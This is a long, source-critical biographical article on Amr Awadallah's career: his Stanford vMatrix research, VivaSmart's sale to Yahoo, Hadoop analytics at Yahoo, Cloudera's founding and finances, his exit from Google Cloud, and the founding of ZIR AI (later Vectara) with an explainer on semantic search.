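# Amr Awadallah: career from Stanford and Yahoo to Cloudera, Google Cloud and Vectara

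## Education, VivaSmart and Yahoo, to 2008: research papers and biographical notes

Amr Awadallah is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and entrepreneur. He studied electrical engineering in Cairo and at Stanford, started the price-comparison company VivaSmart in 1999, and joined Yahoo when it bought VivaSmart in June 2000. He left Yahoo in 2008, spent about three months at the venture capital firm Accel Partners, and co-founded the data company Cloudera that October. He moved to Google Cloud in 2019 and later co-founded the AI company Vectara, originally called ZIR AI. Many profiles still list him as Vectara's chief executive, but listings from August to December 2026 give that title to his co-founder Tallat Shafaat.

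Awadallah holds bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering from Cairo University and a doctorate in the same subject from Stanford, according to QCon's *Amr Awadallah*, a speaker biography for a 2010 software conference. Later conference biographies from O'Reilly (2018) and TWIML (*Amr Awadallah*) list the same degrees. Organisers usually print what speakers send them, so all three biographies probably come from Awadallah himself, and their agreement is weak evidence. None gives dates for the degrees, but he had the doctorate by 2010, when QCon listed it.

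Awadallah's doctorate also produced research papers, which are better evidence than a biography. According to *Draft:Amr Awadallah*, a draft Wikipedia article, his dissertation was about vMatrix, a backward-compatible system meant to make internet applications more interactive, more reliable and easier to scale. He published at least three papers on vMatrix with Mendel Rosenblum of Stanford, in 2002, 2004 and 2006. By then he had already started and sold a company.

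### VivaSmart

VivaSmart grew out of Booksmart, a site that Stanford student Thai Tran built for a senior project after hearing someone complain at the university bookstore. Booksmart compared the bookstore's textbook prices with those of online shops. Tran and Awadallah then founded VivaSmart (in June 1999, according to QCon) and extended the comparisons beyond books. Students could also offer each other used goods on the site and compare asking prices with what shops charged for the same items new. The service spread to Princeton, Penn State and other campuses, and other websites, including the consumer-review site Epinions, ran its shopping engine on their own pages.

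Some later biographies call the company Aptivia, but Yahoo bought it as VivaSmart, Inc., the name used in Yahoo's accounts.

Those accounts are the best record of the sale. Yahoo's *Form 8-K/A* (2001), a report to the US securities regulator, dates the acquisition to June 30, 2000 and puts the price at $8.9 million. Yahoo's *Form 10-Q* (2000), a quarterly report filed closer to the sale, adds that Yahoo paid by issuing 72,953 of its shares. That is about $122 a share, if the shares made up the whole price. O'Reilly and TWIML both date the sale to July 2000, which is off by only a day.

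By Yahoo's standards it was a small deal. The company had completed twenty acquisitions by the end of August 2000. It accounted for eight of them in the same way as VivaSmart, and among those eight VivaSmart's price ranked sixth, far below the $48.6 million for Viaweb, a maker of software for online stores. Two months after VivaSmart, Yahoo issued about 3.4 million shares and options for eGroups, an email-list service. Still, $8.9 million was a good price for a company one year old, whose results Yahoo judged too small to matter to its own accounts. (Yahoo took in more than $500 million in the first half of 2000, so a business could have had real sales and still fallen under that bar.)

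It is less clear what Yahoo thought it was buying. According to QCon's biography, Yahoo used VivaSmart's technology as "the core of the Yahoo! shopping service". Yahoo's filings neither confirm this nor rule it out. Yahoo booked $7.7 million of the price as goodwill, the part that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets such as equipment or finished software. Yahoo did put a figure on the technology in some other small acquisitions. It paid roughly $9.9 million for Log-Me-On, a four-developer browser project, and assigned $9.8 million of that to unfinished research. It published no such figure for VivaSmart. A high share of goodwill would fit a purchase made mostly for the founders, but also one made for software that accountants found hard to value separately. QCon's claim is plausible because a price-comparison engine had an obvious use in a shopping service, but the biography is the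 only source for it.

### vMatrix

All three vMatrix papers appeared while Awadallah was working at Yahoo. They deal with a problem that any company running many websites would have known well. Awadallah and Rosenblum (2004) wrote in *The vMatrix* that most internet services ran on servers assigned to them in advance. A server set up for one service stayed with it, even when it was idle and another service was overloaded.

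The obvious remedy is to copy the busy service onto the idle server. Awadallah and Rosenblum attributed the difficulty of doing this to three kinds of dependency. A service depends on software, including a particular operating system, libraries and add-on modules from other suppliers, often in versions that conflict with what another service needs. It depends on hardware, since an operating system set up for one network card or disk controller may not start on a machine with different ones. It also depends on people, which Awadallah and Rosenblum considered the most important dependency, probably because engineers install and adjust a service by hand over months and keep much of what they did only in their heads, so reinstalling it elsewhere means finding them.

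Their solution was to run the service in a virtual machine and move the whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and programs, and stored as a file. A program called a virtual machine monitor runs virtual machines on a physical computer. It gives each one an imitation processor, memory, disk and network card, and passes requests made to these on to the real equipment.

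To move a service, an engineer first installs it in a virtual machine and gets it working. The monitor saves the state of that machine to a file, and someone copies the file to another physical computer that runs the same monitor. The monitor there opens the file and starts the virtual machine. This removes the software dependency, because the file contains the operating system, libraries and add-on modules. It also removes the hardware dependency, because the second monitor imitates the same network card as the first, whatever card the computer really has. The engineers who installed the service need not be there, because nobody has to repeat the installation.

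Moving a whole virtual machine is also cleaner than moving one running program, because the operating system moves with it. A single program has ties to the operating system around it, such as open files and network connections, and some of these can require the old computer to stay on after the program has moved.

The 2004 paper's subtitle is *Server Switching*. As an example of what this could save, suppose a company runs a finance site, which is busiest while the stock market is open, and a sports site, which is busiest in the evening. The numbers of servers below are invented.

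| | Finance site | Sports site | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading hours | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Evening | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Servers bought for each site's own peak | 100 | 90 | 190 |

With fixed assignment, the company has to buy 190 servers. With a shared pool it needs 130, nearly a third fewer, because the two sites never use more than that at once. When the market closes, the finance site frees 80 servers. The monitors on 60 of them suspend the finance virtual machine and start a sports one, and the other 20 stand idle. In the morning the monitors reverse the change.

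The saving depends on the two sites peaking at different times. If a market panic runs into the evening of a championship final, they may need 190 servers between them and have only 130. Copying a machine also copies its disk, and if two copies both take in new data, their contents soon differ. The method therefore suits servers that build pages from a database kept elsewhere much better than it suits the database itself.

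The file is also large, which makes it slow to send. A Cambridge group that was building a similar system, XenoServer, and cited vMatrix as earlier work gave some idea of the delay. In *Global-scale service deployment in the XenoServer platform* (2004), Kotsovinos, Moreton and colleagues tested an ordinary web server whose files totalled about 2.3 gigabytes. They slowed the network to 108 kilobytes a second to imitate a link between Cambridge and New York. Copying all the files at that speed would take about six hours. The group instead kept standard operating-system files at the destination and sent only what a customer had changed, about 1 percent of the total in this case. The web server was then running in less than 41 seconds, most of which was spent starting the operating system. Resuming a machine from a saved snapshot skipped that step and took just over two seconds.

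These timings are for XenoServer, which used a different monitor and its own method of distribution, so they do not measure the performance of vMatrix. They do support an idea the two systems shared, that it is useful to save a machine's running state along with its disk. The Cambridge group also described vMatrix in these terms, as close to disk imaging (copying a whole disk to clone a computer), except that it also captured the run-time state and distributed the result to servers for easier configuration.

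Awadallah and Rosenblum were working in a crowded field. Their first paper, in August 2002, was about dynamic content, pages that a program builds for each visitor. Content-delivery networks keep copies of web files on servers close to users. They handle fixed files easily, but to serve dynamic pages from nearby, they also have to run the program there. Six months earlier, Whitaker, Shaw and Gribble (2002), in *Denali*, had proposed virtual machines for the same purpose. Their chief concern was safety, because a network's owner would be running code from strangers, and that code, in a virtual machine, would have no direct way even to name another virtual machine's resources. Also in 2002, Michael Kozuch and M. Satyanarayanan published Internet Suspend/Resume, which captured the state of a single computer and moved it across a network to another place.

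In a later paper, Awadallah and Rosenblum (2006) applied vMatrix to servers for first-person shooter games, where a long delay between player and server spoils the play. They presented backward compatibility as the main advantage, because an operator could move any existing game of this type onto the platform without changing the code of the server or the players' program. Several games could also share one network of machines, which would lower the cost for each. The dissertation's subtitle also emphasizes backward compatibility.

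Virtual machine monitors were much older than any of this work, and the 2004 paper itself calls them a classic concept. Rosenblum and Garfinkel, in a survey article, traced them to the mainframe computers of more than thirty years before. Cheap hardware and better operating systems had made them unnecessary by the 1980s, but researchers later took them up again. That research led to VMware, the first supplier of monitors for commodity computers and, by the time of the survey, Rosenblum's employer. Rosenblum, Awadallah's co-author, was therefore one of the people who knew most about the subject. Awadallah's own contribution was to use monitors to distribute and relocate internet services.

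The speaker biographies emphasize data in describing Awadallah's years at Yahoo and do not mention vMatrix. They give no indication that Yahoo used it, though that would be a natural guess because the company ran both a finance site and a sports site.

### Yahoo and Hadoop

In June 2000 Yahoo delivered about 690 million page views a day, more than twice the figure of a year before. Advertising brought in $457 million of its $503.8 million in revenue for the first half of that year. Yahoo booked this income as advertisements appeared on pages that people viewed, and it had to defer part of the revenue if it fell short of the minimum number of appearances it had guaranteed an advertiser. Its accounts therefore depended on accurate page-view records, which were also the raw data for working out which services people used and how.

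Awadallah rose to vice president of product intelligence engineering, according to TWIML and O'Reilly. QCon gives his title as "Vice President of Engineering" and describes a team that did data analysis and business intelligence (reports and measurements for managers) across Yahoo's online services. The biographies don't list any posts between his arrival in 2000 and the vice-presidency, or the systems the group used before Hadoop, the software they associate with him.

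The usual tool for this work in the early 2000s was a data warehouse. Programs read the raw logs, reduced them to summaries and loaded the summaries into a database with a fixed structure, where analysts could query them. This worked well for questions that somebody had foreseen. But if the summaries held daily totals for each site, an analyst couldn't use them to find out what visitors did in the minute before they left. The analyst had to go back to the raw logs, which at a company like Yahoo were too big for one computer to read in a reasonable time.

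Murthy (2009), a Yahoo engineer who had worked on Hadoop full time since March 2006, said in a talk that a single computer needs 11 days to read data on the scale of hundreds of terabytes, while a thousand computers that each read a thousandth of the data need about 15 minutes. To read 100 terabytes in 11 days, the single computer would have to read about 105 megabytes per second without a break. But if each machine breaks down once every three years on average, a thousand of them will have about one breakdown a day, and a job that has to start again after each breakdown may never finish.

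Hadoop is open-source software that stores and processes very large data sets across many ordinary computers, and it is designed on the assumption that some of them will fail. It splits each file into large blocks and keeps copies of each block, normally three, on different machines. When an analyst submits a job, Hadoop sends the program to the machines that already hold the blocks, which is far quicker than moving the data to the program.

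Suppose the job is to count the page views of each Yahoo site. Each machine reads its own blocks and, for every line of the log, records the site and the number one. Hadoop then gathers all the records for the finance site on one machine and all those for the sports site on another, and these machines add them up. The first stage is called "map" and the last "reduce", so the whole method is called MapReduce. If a machine fails halfway through, Hadoop gives its share of the work to another machine that has a copy of the same blocks, and the rest of the job carries on.

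For a group like Awadallah's, the attraction was that analysts could ask new questions of the raw logs and get answers the same day. It is uncertain how far his group had got with this by 2008. Hadoop became a separate project only in 2006, so his work with it fell within the last two and a half of his eight years at Yahoo. Yahoo was still making the change more than a year after he left. In October 2009, the analyst site DBMS2 reported in *Yahoo wants to do decapetabyte-scale data warehousing in Hadoop*, based on a conversation with a Yahoo development manager, that the company was moving as much of its analytics to Hadoop as it could. Yahoo hoped to have Hadoop managing tens of petabytes, with reasonable data-warehouse functions, within a year or so. In 2008, therefore, Yahoo presumably still ran a good part of its analysis on other systems.

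Awadallah's group used Hadoop but did not build it. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella wrote the original software, and Cutting told Fortune in 2014 that the two had made only limited progress before tens of Yahoo engineers, including Murthy, spent several more years making it stable. The biographies likewise describe Awadallah as a user of Hadoop. TWIML and O'Reilly count the group he ran among "the very first" anywhere to analyse business data with it, while the 2010 QCon text describes only a team that used it "extensively". No contemporary report supports the stronger wording, but it is easy to believe, since Yahoo was paying for much of Hadoop's development and its analysts were bound to be among the first people with access to it.

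Awadallah left Yahoo around July 2008, according to TWIML's dates. Few companies outside the largest web firms then had as much data as Yahoo, or people who had used Hadoop every day on that much data. Six years later, Cafarella told Fortune that everyone now had the data problems that only Yahoo and Google had once had.

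## Cloudera, 2008 to 2019: company filings and product history

Awadallah went from Yahoo to Accel Partners, where he was an entrepreneur in residence for about three months. Venture capital firms offer this post to people who have started a company before and may well start another. It gives them a desk, contacts and time to decide what to build, and the firm is usually the first investor to hear about it. Jeff Hammerbacher, who had led Facebook's data team, held the same post at the time. According to Accel's *Cloudera*, a company profile, the two men founded Cloudera in the firm's Palo Alto office and worked closely with Ping Li, an Accel partner. Accel led the first two investments in Cloudera, so it has some interest in presenting its office as the place where the company began.

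### Four founders and three founding dates

The other two founders were Christophe Bisciglia, from Google, and Mike Olson, from Oracle, which had bought his database company Sleepycat in 2006. StorageNewsletter's *All Facts and Figures on Cloudera, in Data Management Solutions for Analytics* (2017) matches each founder to a different company (Google, Yahoo, Oracle and Facebook), and Accel's profile also lists Google and Oracle. Some summaries of Cloudera's history wrongly place Bisciglia and Hammerbacher at Yahoo with Awadallah. Three of the four founders came from web companies with enormous amounts of data. Only Olson had run a business selling database software, which probably explains why he became chief executive.

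Sources date Cloudera's founding to June, August or October 2008, and each date coincides with an early company event. Cloudera became a Delaware corporation in June, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2019). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2016), a confidential draft for its initial public offering, records that on August 22 the board adopted a share plan and gave Olson the right to buy five million shares for a total of $125. The interviewer in icrunchdata's *Cloudera Co-Founder Amr Awadallah Talks Analytics and Gaming* dates the founding to August. In October, Li joined the board and Olson received a formal offer letter, and TWIML's biography of Awadallah dates the founding to that month.

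October fits Awadallah's movements best, since his three months at Accel began around July. Accel must also have arranged its investment around then, although the $5 million round became public only in March 2009. The June date is harder to reconcile with Accel's account. If TWIML's dates are right, the corporation existed before Awadallah left Yahoo, and someone else may have filed the papers.

### Selling free software

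Hadoop was free to download. In a talk transcribed as STVP's *Opportunities Abound in the Big Data Space* (2024), Olson told a Stanford audience that Cloudera's business was commercializing it.

A bank that wanted to use Hadoop in 2009 could get the code for free, but it also needed several companion programs for tasks such as running queries or moving data in and out. Separate groups of volunteers and companies wrote these programs and released them on their own schedules. The bank had to find versions that worked together, install them on perhaps a hundred machines and work out why jobs failed. Yahoo had engineers to do this work, but most banks did not.

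Cloudera's first product was a distribution, a set of these programs that its engineers had tested together. It was free too, and Cloudera charged for support and consulting. Doug Cutting joined as chief architect in 2009, so customers could buy support from a company that employed one of Hadoop's original authors. Cloudera also sold training, which was useful because few people knew how to run the software.

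Support alone is a weak business, because a rival can support the same free code for less. Cloudera therefore added proprietary programs and sold them by subscription with the rest. Some helped administrators run and monitor large groups of machines. Others handled security. One encrypted the stored data, and another kept the keys on separate machines, so that a thief who broke into one place would not get both. In its draft filing, Cloudera called the mixture "hybrid open source software" and complained of "free riders" who took from open-source projects and gave nothing back. Vanian (2017) reported in *Data Crunching Startup Cloudera Just Filed to Go Public* that Hortonworks, Cloudera's main rival, relied more on consulting.

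Cloudera (2019) reported revenue of $479.9 million for the year to January 2019, of which $406.3 million, or 85 percent, came from subscriptions. But a company with good engineers could still use the free code without paying anyone, and Cloudera's filings list customers' own IT departments among its competitors.

### Chief technology officer

Awadallah was chief technology officer throughout. His public talks are the clearest record of his work in the role. For example, he explained how large companies were using Hadoop in a university symposium talk titled *Key Usage Patterns for Apache Hadoop in the Enterprise*. Cloudera was a young company with an unfamiliar product, so it needed someone who could explain it to engineers and to the people who approve budgets, and Awadallah could speak as a former user.

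It is much harder to say what Awadallah did inside the company. Cloudera named only three executive officers in December 2016: the chief executive Tom Reilly, who had succeeded Olson in 2013, the finance chief Jim Frankola, and Olson, by then chairman and chief strategy officer. Awadallah was neither on that list nor a director, and his signature is not on Cloudera's *S-1/A Filing* (2017), an amended version from the following April. This may not mean that he had little say in running the company, because the list was so short that it also left out whoever led engineering and sales.

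Filings are the wrong kind of record for judging Awadallah's own contribution. They cover revenue, losses, large contracts and the pay of top executives. If he changed a product's design or persuaded a bank to buy it, the result would be included in the revenue figure along with the work of more than a thousand other people.

Awadallah's title changed to global chief technology officer, probably in 2018 or 2019. O'Reilly's conference biography still called him "cofounder and CTO" in 2018, and the longer title appears in TWIML's listing for a 2019 conference. Zonebourse, a French market-data site, dates the change to 2013, the year Reilly arrived, but market-data sites often apply a person's last title to their whole time in a post.

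### Schema-on-read and schema-on-write

The technical idea most closely associated with Awadallah is the distinction between schema-on-write and schema-on-read, two ways of storing data. A schema describes how data is organised, for example by listing the names of a table's columns and the kind of value each holds. Under schema-on-write, engineers fit data to a fixed structure before they store it. Under schema-on-read, they store the data raw, and it gets a structure only when someone queries it.

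Suppose a website logs a line for every page view, with the time, the page and a code for whether the page loaded. On March 13 the site's engineers start logging the visitor's device too.

| Date | Line in the log |
|---|---|
| March 12 | 14:05:11 /finance 200 |
| March 13 | 14:05:11 /finance 200 phone |

With schema-on-write, the database has a table with three columns, and a loading program cuts each line into three values. On March 13, the table has no column for the fourth value. The loading program either rejects the new lines or drops the word "phone", depending on how it was written. To keep the device, an administrator has to add a column, and an engineer has to change and test the loading program. If this takes six weeks and the company deletes its raw logs after loading them, it loses six weeks of device information.

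With schema-on-read, Hadoop copies the log files as they are, and nobody has to do anything on March 13. In late April an analyst wonders how many visitors use phones and writes a query that splits each line at the spaces, reads the fourth item as the device, and leaves the device blank if there is no fourth item. The query works immediately on every line since March 13, including those stored before anyone thought of the question.

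Awadallah based his case for Hadoop on this kind of freedom. The abstract of his symposium talk promised "more flexible analysis on more types of data". Ofer Mendelevitch argued more fully, in a post excerpted in *Schema on Read?* (Durusau, 2013), that a traditional database keeps whatever fits its schema and typically loses everything else. O'Reilly's *Data Modeling in Hadoop* adds that this approach causes delays, because people have to agree on a schema before they can load any data. The argument is strongest when nobody yet knows what questions they will ask of the data, which had been the problem with Yahoo's summaries.

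In early 2008, before Cloudera existed, the database researchers David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker published an attack on MapReduce, Hadoop's method of processing, calling it a major step backwards. According to a summary in Abedi's (2019) course slides, they argued, among other things, that schemas are good and that it is good to keep them separate from the programs that use the data. If each analyst's query contains its own instructions for reading the data, each analyst also has to clean the data, and two of them may do it differently.

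Suppose the web log has a million page views for March, 400,000 of them from before the change. Of the 600,000 later views, 150,000 came from phones. An analyst who treats a blank device as a desktop computer reports that 15 percent of views came from phones, while one who leaves out the blank lines reports 25 percent. Both use the same files, and neither sees an error message. Oracle's *Schema on Read vs Schema on Write* gives a smaller example, in which one query reads a column as numbers and another reads it as text. Only the first query would sort 9 before 10.

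Schema-on-read also takes more computing time, because any conversion happens while the query runs, as Starburst's *Schema on Read* explains. If cleaning a month of logs takes ten minutes, schema-on-write does it once, while three hundred queries that each clean the logs again add up to fifty hours of cleaning. *To Schema On Read or to Schema On Write* (2015) objected that a company gets no real value from its stored data until somebody works out a logical structure for it.

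The usual reply is to do both. The company keeps the raw files, and when a question becomes routine, an engineer writes a cleaned copy with fixed columns for everyone to query. Oracle's article cites Parquet and ORC, two file formats common in Hadoop, as examples of schema-on-write inside a schema-on-read system. The objection mostly still holds for regular reports, but the raw log remains available to answer new questions and to fix mistakes in the cleaning. The company then has to store a second copy of the data and keep track of both.

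The choice depends mainly on how often people will read the data and how well they can predict what they will ask of it. Cloudera's own products ended up between the two approaches. By 2019 the company was selling a data warehouse, and its platform included Kudu, a store for structured, relational data.

Biographies credit Awadallah with coining "schema-on-read" and "schema-on-write", but the evidence doesn't establish that he did. Other people were certainly using the terms within a few years. Durusau's post dates from April 2013, and *Schema-on-Read vs Schema-on-Write* (Pasqua, 2014) explained them for MarkLogic, a rival database company. These uses are too late to show whether Awadallah invented the terms around 2008 or 2009, a colleague did, or several people came up with such natural phrases separately. Proof would require a dated text by Awadallah and no earlier use by anyone else.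 The practice of schema-on-read is older than the name, since any program that reads a plain text file has to decide what the lines mean as it reads them. Awadallah's job and talks make it reasonable to say that he helped spread the distinction.

### From Intel's money to the flotation

Cloudera raised $25 million in 2010 and $40 million in 2011. In 2014, Intel invested $741.8 million at $30.92 a share, which valued the company at about $4.1 billion. Half of Intel's money went to Cloudera. Intel used the other half to buy shares from existing holders, including Accel, Olson and Frankola, and employees could also sell. StorageNewsletter puts Cloudera's total funding at $1,041 million, which appears to include all of Intel's purchase. If so, the company itself received about $670 million.

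Cloudera listed on the New York Stock Exchange on April 28, 2017. It priced its shares at $15, less than half of what Intel had paid, valuing the company at about $1.9 billion, according to Fortune's *Cloudera Prices Latest Tech IPO* (2017). The first 15 million shares raised $225 million. The banks then exercised their option to buy more, and Cloudera (2017) reported a final total of 17.25 million shares. At $15 each, those shares raised about $259 million before fees.

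Cloudera was growing fast but making large losses. In the year to January 2017 it lost $187.3 million on revenue of $261 million, after losing $203.1 million on $166 million the year before, according to Fox Business' *Cloudera Files For IPO Amid Resurgence In Stock Debuts*. Cloudera's 2019 annual report gives the 2017 loss as $158.4 million, probably because of a change in accounting rules. Hortonworks was in a similar position. According to 451 Research's *An earthbound IPO for Cloudera*, the stock market valued Hortonworks at 3.5 times its annual revenue. At the same multiple, Cloudera would have been worth about $0.9 billion, so investors in its IPO paid roughly twice as much for each dollar of revenue. Demand was still strong enough to push the shares above $18 on the first day.

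It is uncertain how much of this Awadallah owned. US rules require a company going public to disclose the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent. Awadallah was neither a director nor an executive officer, and StorageNewsletter's list of the main stockholders does not include him, so he probably held less than 5 percent. At the flotation price, 5 percent would have been worth $95 million, so his stake was probably worth less than that, possibly much less. He may also have sold shares to Intel in 2014.

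### Cloud competition and the merger

Cloudera's 2016 draft filing listed older database suppliers first among its competitors and cloud providers second. Its 2019 annual report listed the cloud providers first and named Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Competing with them was awkward because Cloudera's customers also ran its software on those companies' servers.

Hadoop's design made it harder for Cloudera to compete with cloud providers. Hadoop stores and processes data on the same computers, so a company that wants to store more data also has to buy more processors. Cloud providers keep files in a separate storage service and rent out processors by the hour, so a customer can store ten years of logs and pay for processing only on days when someone queries them. In its annual report, Cloudera promised a new platform that would also separate storage from processing, but the company had not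 yet released it.

Cloudera and Hortonworks agreed to merge in October 2018. Each Hortonworks share became 1.305 Cloudera shares, which gave Cloudera's shareholders about 60 percent of the combined company and Hortonworks' shareholders about 40 percent. In their joint prospectus (Cloudera, 2018), the companies said they expected to save about $130 million a year by 2021 and to have more money for research and sales. The merger also ended competition between two companies that sold support for much the same free software.

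The merger with Hortonworks closed in January 2019 and did not bring profits quickly. Cloudera lost $192.6 million in the year to that month, and its accumulated losses grew by $190 million in the next six months, to $1.34 billion. Cloudera (2019) reported subscription revenue of $164.1 million for the quarter to July 2019, up from $95.8 million, but the earlier figure did not include Hortonworks. In June the company cut its forecast and its shares fell by about 40 percent. Reilly and Olson left, and Cloudera made its chairman, Martin Cole, interim chief executive.

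Awadallah left a few months later and went to Google Cloud. Zonebourse lists October 1, 2019 as the end of his post, the only precise date available. It may be a placeholder for the month, because the same listing gives January 1, 2020 as the start date for his next company. His departure fits a general change of leadership, though after eleven years as a founder he may have had other reasons to leave.

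Cloudera's finances were better by then than its net losses suggest. Cloudera (2020) reported that operations used $36.8 million of cash in the year to January 2020, but that included $60.5 million in merger-related payments. Without those payments, operations would have generated about $24 million of cash.

In October 2021, two years after Awadallah's departure, the investment firms KKR and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice bought Cloudera for about $5.3 billion in cash and took it private. Intel had sold its stake back to the company in December 2020 for $314 million, well under half of what it had paid. The 2021 price also covered Hortonworks, so it is not directly comparable to Cloudera's $4.1 billion valuation in 2014. The 60 percent that Cloudera's holders had kept in the merger would have been worth about $3.2 billion, ignoring shares that the company issued or bought back between the merger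 and the sale.

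## Google Cloud and the founding of ZIR AI, 2019 to 2022: press reports and company records

After Cloudera, Awadallah became vice president of developer relations at Google Cloud, in November 2019 according to the Doha Forum's speaker biography. He told AI Time Journal that he already knew he wanted to start another company, but wanted a break first because starting one is stressful. He said this after starting Vectara, so hindsight may have shaped his account.

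### Developer relations at Google Cloud

Developer relations is the part of a technology company that helps outside programmers use its products. Its staff write guides and sample programs, give talks, answer questions, and tell the company's engineers where outside programmers get stuck. For example, a shop may want to store product photographs on Google's computers. The shop's program has to send requests to Google's storage service in a form that Google has defined, called an application programming interface, or API. If the instructions are confusing, the shop's programmer may give up and use Amazon instead.

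Software Engineering Daily's *Developer Relations at Google with Luke Mahe* (2021) describes developer relations as bridging a gap between Google's engineers and the programmers who use their services, and notes that Google had been doing it for 15 years. Awadallah therefore took over work that was already established at Google. It resembled the public side of his job at Cloudera, though he now worked for a Cloudera competitor.

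There is little record of what he did in the post. Podchaser lists an interview of a little over half an hour, in which he discussed his role, the problems of large customers and how Google Cloud differed from its rivals. The longest part, about six and a half minutes, was on why Google wanted an "open" cloud, a natural subject for him after eleven years of selling open-source software. The listing gives only topics and times, so it doesn't show which programmes he started or whether more programmers used Google Cloud as a result.

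### The essay and the departure

On June 13, 2021, Awadallah published an essay of about 10,000 words on LinkedIn, titled "We Are One". He renounced his past hatred of Jewish people in the essay, which he presented as his "redemption story", according to Jewish Journal's *Google Exec Out After Admitting He Used to Be Antisemitic* (2021). He argued that people on both sides of the Arab-Israeli conflict learn to fear each other, and that nobody should judge a whole group by the acts of a few. He criticised the Israeli government and Hamas, and urged Palestinians to protest without violence.

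Some readers praised the essay, but several colleagues objected. Daniel Golding, a Google director, replied publicly that it had made the position of a Jewish leader at the company almost untenable. Golding asked why Awadallah had written it under his Google title and criticised him for leaving out the flight of 75,000 Jews from Egypt. According to Silicon UK's *Google Parts Ways With Cloudera Cofounder*, staff in developer relations, who represented Google to outside programmers, felt that the essay made their job harder.

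Employees also told CNBC that Awadallah's leadership had frustrated them for months. They raised both subjects at a staff meeting on July 14, where he defended the essay and said his critics had misunderstood it. A human resources employee had to step in several times. Channel Futures noted that the employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Other outlets mostly repeated CNBC's account of the meeting, so they do little to corroborate it.

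The next day Eyal Manor, Google Cloud's vice president of engineering and product, told employees in an email first reported by CNBC that "today is Amr Awadallah's last day at Google". Manor immediately put the developer relations group under Ben Jackson, the director responsible for documentation, and thanked staff for speaking up about the group's culture.

ITPro's *Google Cloud parts ways with developer relations VP following antisemitism row* described the departure neutrally. Silicon UK wrote in one place that Awadallah "stepped down", while Digital Boom's *Google Cloud fires Amr Awadallah after 'anti-jews backlash'* called it a dismissal. In the published parts of the email, Manor gave Awadallah's last day and the new reporting lines, but did not write whether Awadallah had resigned or been dismissed, and gave no explicit reason. Google confirmed to Jewish Journal that he had left,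 but did not comment further.

Awadallah wrote on Facebook that he was "in complete shock" and admired everyone he had worked with at Google. A resignation he had planned would be unlikely to shock him, so Google probably made the decision, though he may have formally resigned at the company's request.

### ZIR AI and its first product

By then ZIR AI, the company that would become Vectara, already had a product. Its other two founders, Amin Ahmad and Tallat Shafaat, had also worked at Google, and between them they knew both halves of a search engine.

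According to Vectara's biographies of its founders, Ahmad had spent ten years at Google Research and led work on question answering and on finding information with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Several Google products used the results. Shafaat had a doctorate from KTH in Stockholm on systems that spread data and work over many computers. The Org's *Tallat M. Shafaat* lists work at Google from 2013 to 2020 on search infrastructure, advertising systems and the knowledge graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Sagetap's *Vectara* (2024), a profile for software buyers, adds that Shafaat helped design Google systems that handled up to 200,000 queries a second.

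Their first product, ZIR Semantic Search, launched on May 14, 2021, according to Product Hunt's *ZIR Semantic Search* (2021). Other companies could build the service into their websites and programs. A customer sent its documents to ZIR AI through an API, then sent each user's question and got back the most relevant passages. Three days after the launch, ZIR AI (2021) announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme offering young companies training, technical help and access to hardware. The announcement named Ahmad as chief executive and did not mention Awadallah, who was still at Google.

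### How semantic search works

Semantic search matches a question to a text by meaning, not only by words. Suppose a customer searches a shop's website for "Can I get my money back?" and the site contains these two sentences. The positions in the table are invented.

| Sentence on the website | Words shared with the question | Position | Distance from the question at (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refund purchases within 30 days." | None | (7, 3) | 1.4 |
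| "Bring back an old phone and get money off a new one." | back, get, money | (3, 7) | 7.1 |

A keyword search engine looks for texts that contain the customer's words. BM25, the standard formula that ZIR AI named as its point of comparison, gives a text points for each word of the question it contains, and more points for rarer words. The sentence about refunds contains none of the words, so it scores zero. The offer on old phones contains three of them and comes first, although it doesn't help the customer.

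An engineer can fix this case by setting the engine to treat "refund" and "money back" as synonyms. But somebody has to think of every such pair in advance, in every language the shop uses.

A semantic search engine uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The table uses two numbers for each position, but real systems use hundreds. Engineers train the network on many examples of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, until it places them near each other. After training on enough requests for money back alongside refund policies, the network places the two close together even when they share no words. The engine returns the sentence nearest to the query, which here is the right one.

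VentureBeat described how the later version of the service searched customers' documents. When a customer added a document, such as a PDF or Word file, the service worked out its structure, converted the text to vectors and stored them. When a user asked a question, the service converted the question to a vector and looked for the closest stored ones. It then ranked the results again by considering the question and each result together.

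The second ranking is useful because the first step is fast but crude. The system can convert millions of passages before a question is asked, but the results can't take that question into account. When it processes the question and a passage together, it can detect, for example, that a refund policy covers only faulty goods. This is too slow for millions of passages but not for a few dozen.

The same method can handle words with several meanings, because the network processes a word along with its neighbours and places a river bank far from a savings bank. It can also match a question in one language to an answer in another, if training has put both in the same part of the map. Keyword search is better for exact strings, such as when a mechanic needs part 4471-B and not the similar 4471-C.

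Speed was a practical obstacle because a neural network does far more arithmetic than a word count. ZIR AI reported that half of its queries took less than 70 milliseconds and 99 percent took less than 150, a delay users would barely notice. It gave no comparable figure for accuracy. In its announcement, the company cited a general finding that neural networks find relevant texts that keyword search misses, but it included no test of its product against a rival.

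Constellation Research's *Amr Awadallah*, the company's entry for a 2022 technology award, describes how ZIR AI tested several databases and chose Aerospike, which took in 50 documents a second, compared with 7 for CockroachDB and 4 for Amazon's DynamoDB. The entry's figures for separate writes per second work out at 200 per document for all three, so ZIR AI was presumably cutting each document into many small pieces. The entry promotes Aerospike as much as ZIR AI, and the speeds apply only to ZIR AI's own way of using these databases.

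ZIR AI also kept its customers' data in Aerospike so that it could rebuild its search index whenever it improved the neural network. A new network converts the same data into different vectors, so the old index can't be used with it. Companies that used Hadoop kept their raw logs for a similar reason.

### Founding dates

Sources disagree about when the company began, and some of their dates are incompatible with Awadallah's time at Google.

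| Source | Date or event | Awadallah's role |
|---|---|---|
| Zonebourse | Founded in 2020 | Founder, and chief executive since 2020 |
| The Org | Shafaat a co-founder from 2020 | Not mentioned |
| ZIR AI | In business by May 2021 | Not mentioned; Ahmad is chief executive |
| Constellation Research | Award entry, 2022 | "Founder and CEO, ZIR AI" |
| *Draft:Amr Awadallah* | Founded in 2022 | Co-founder |
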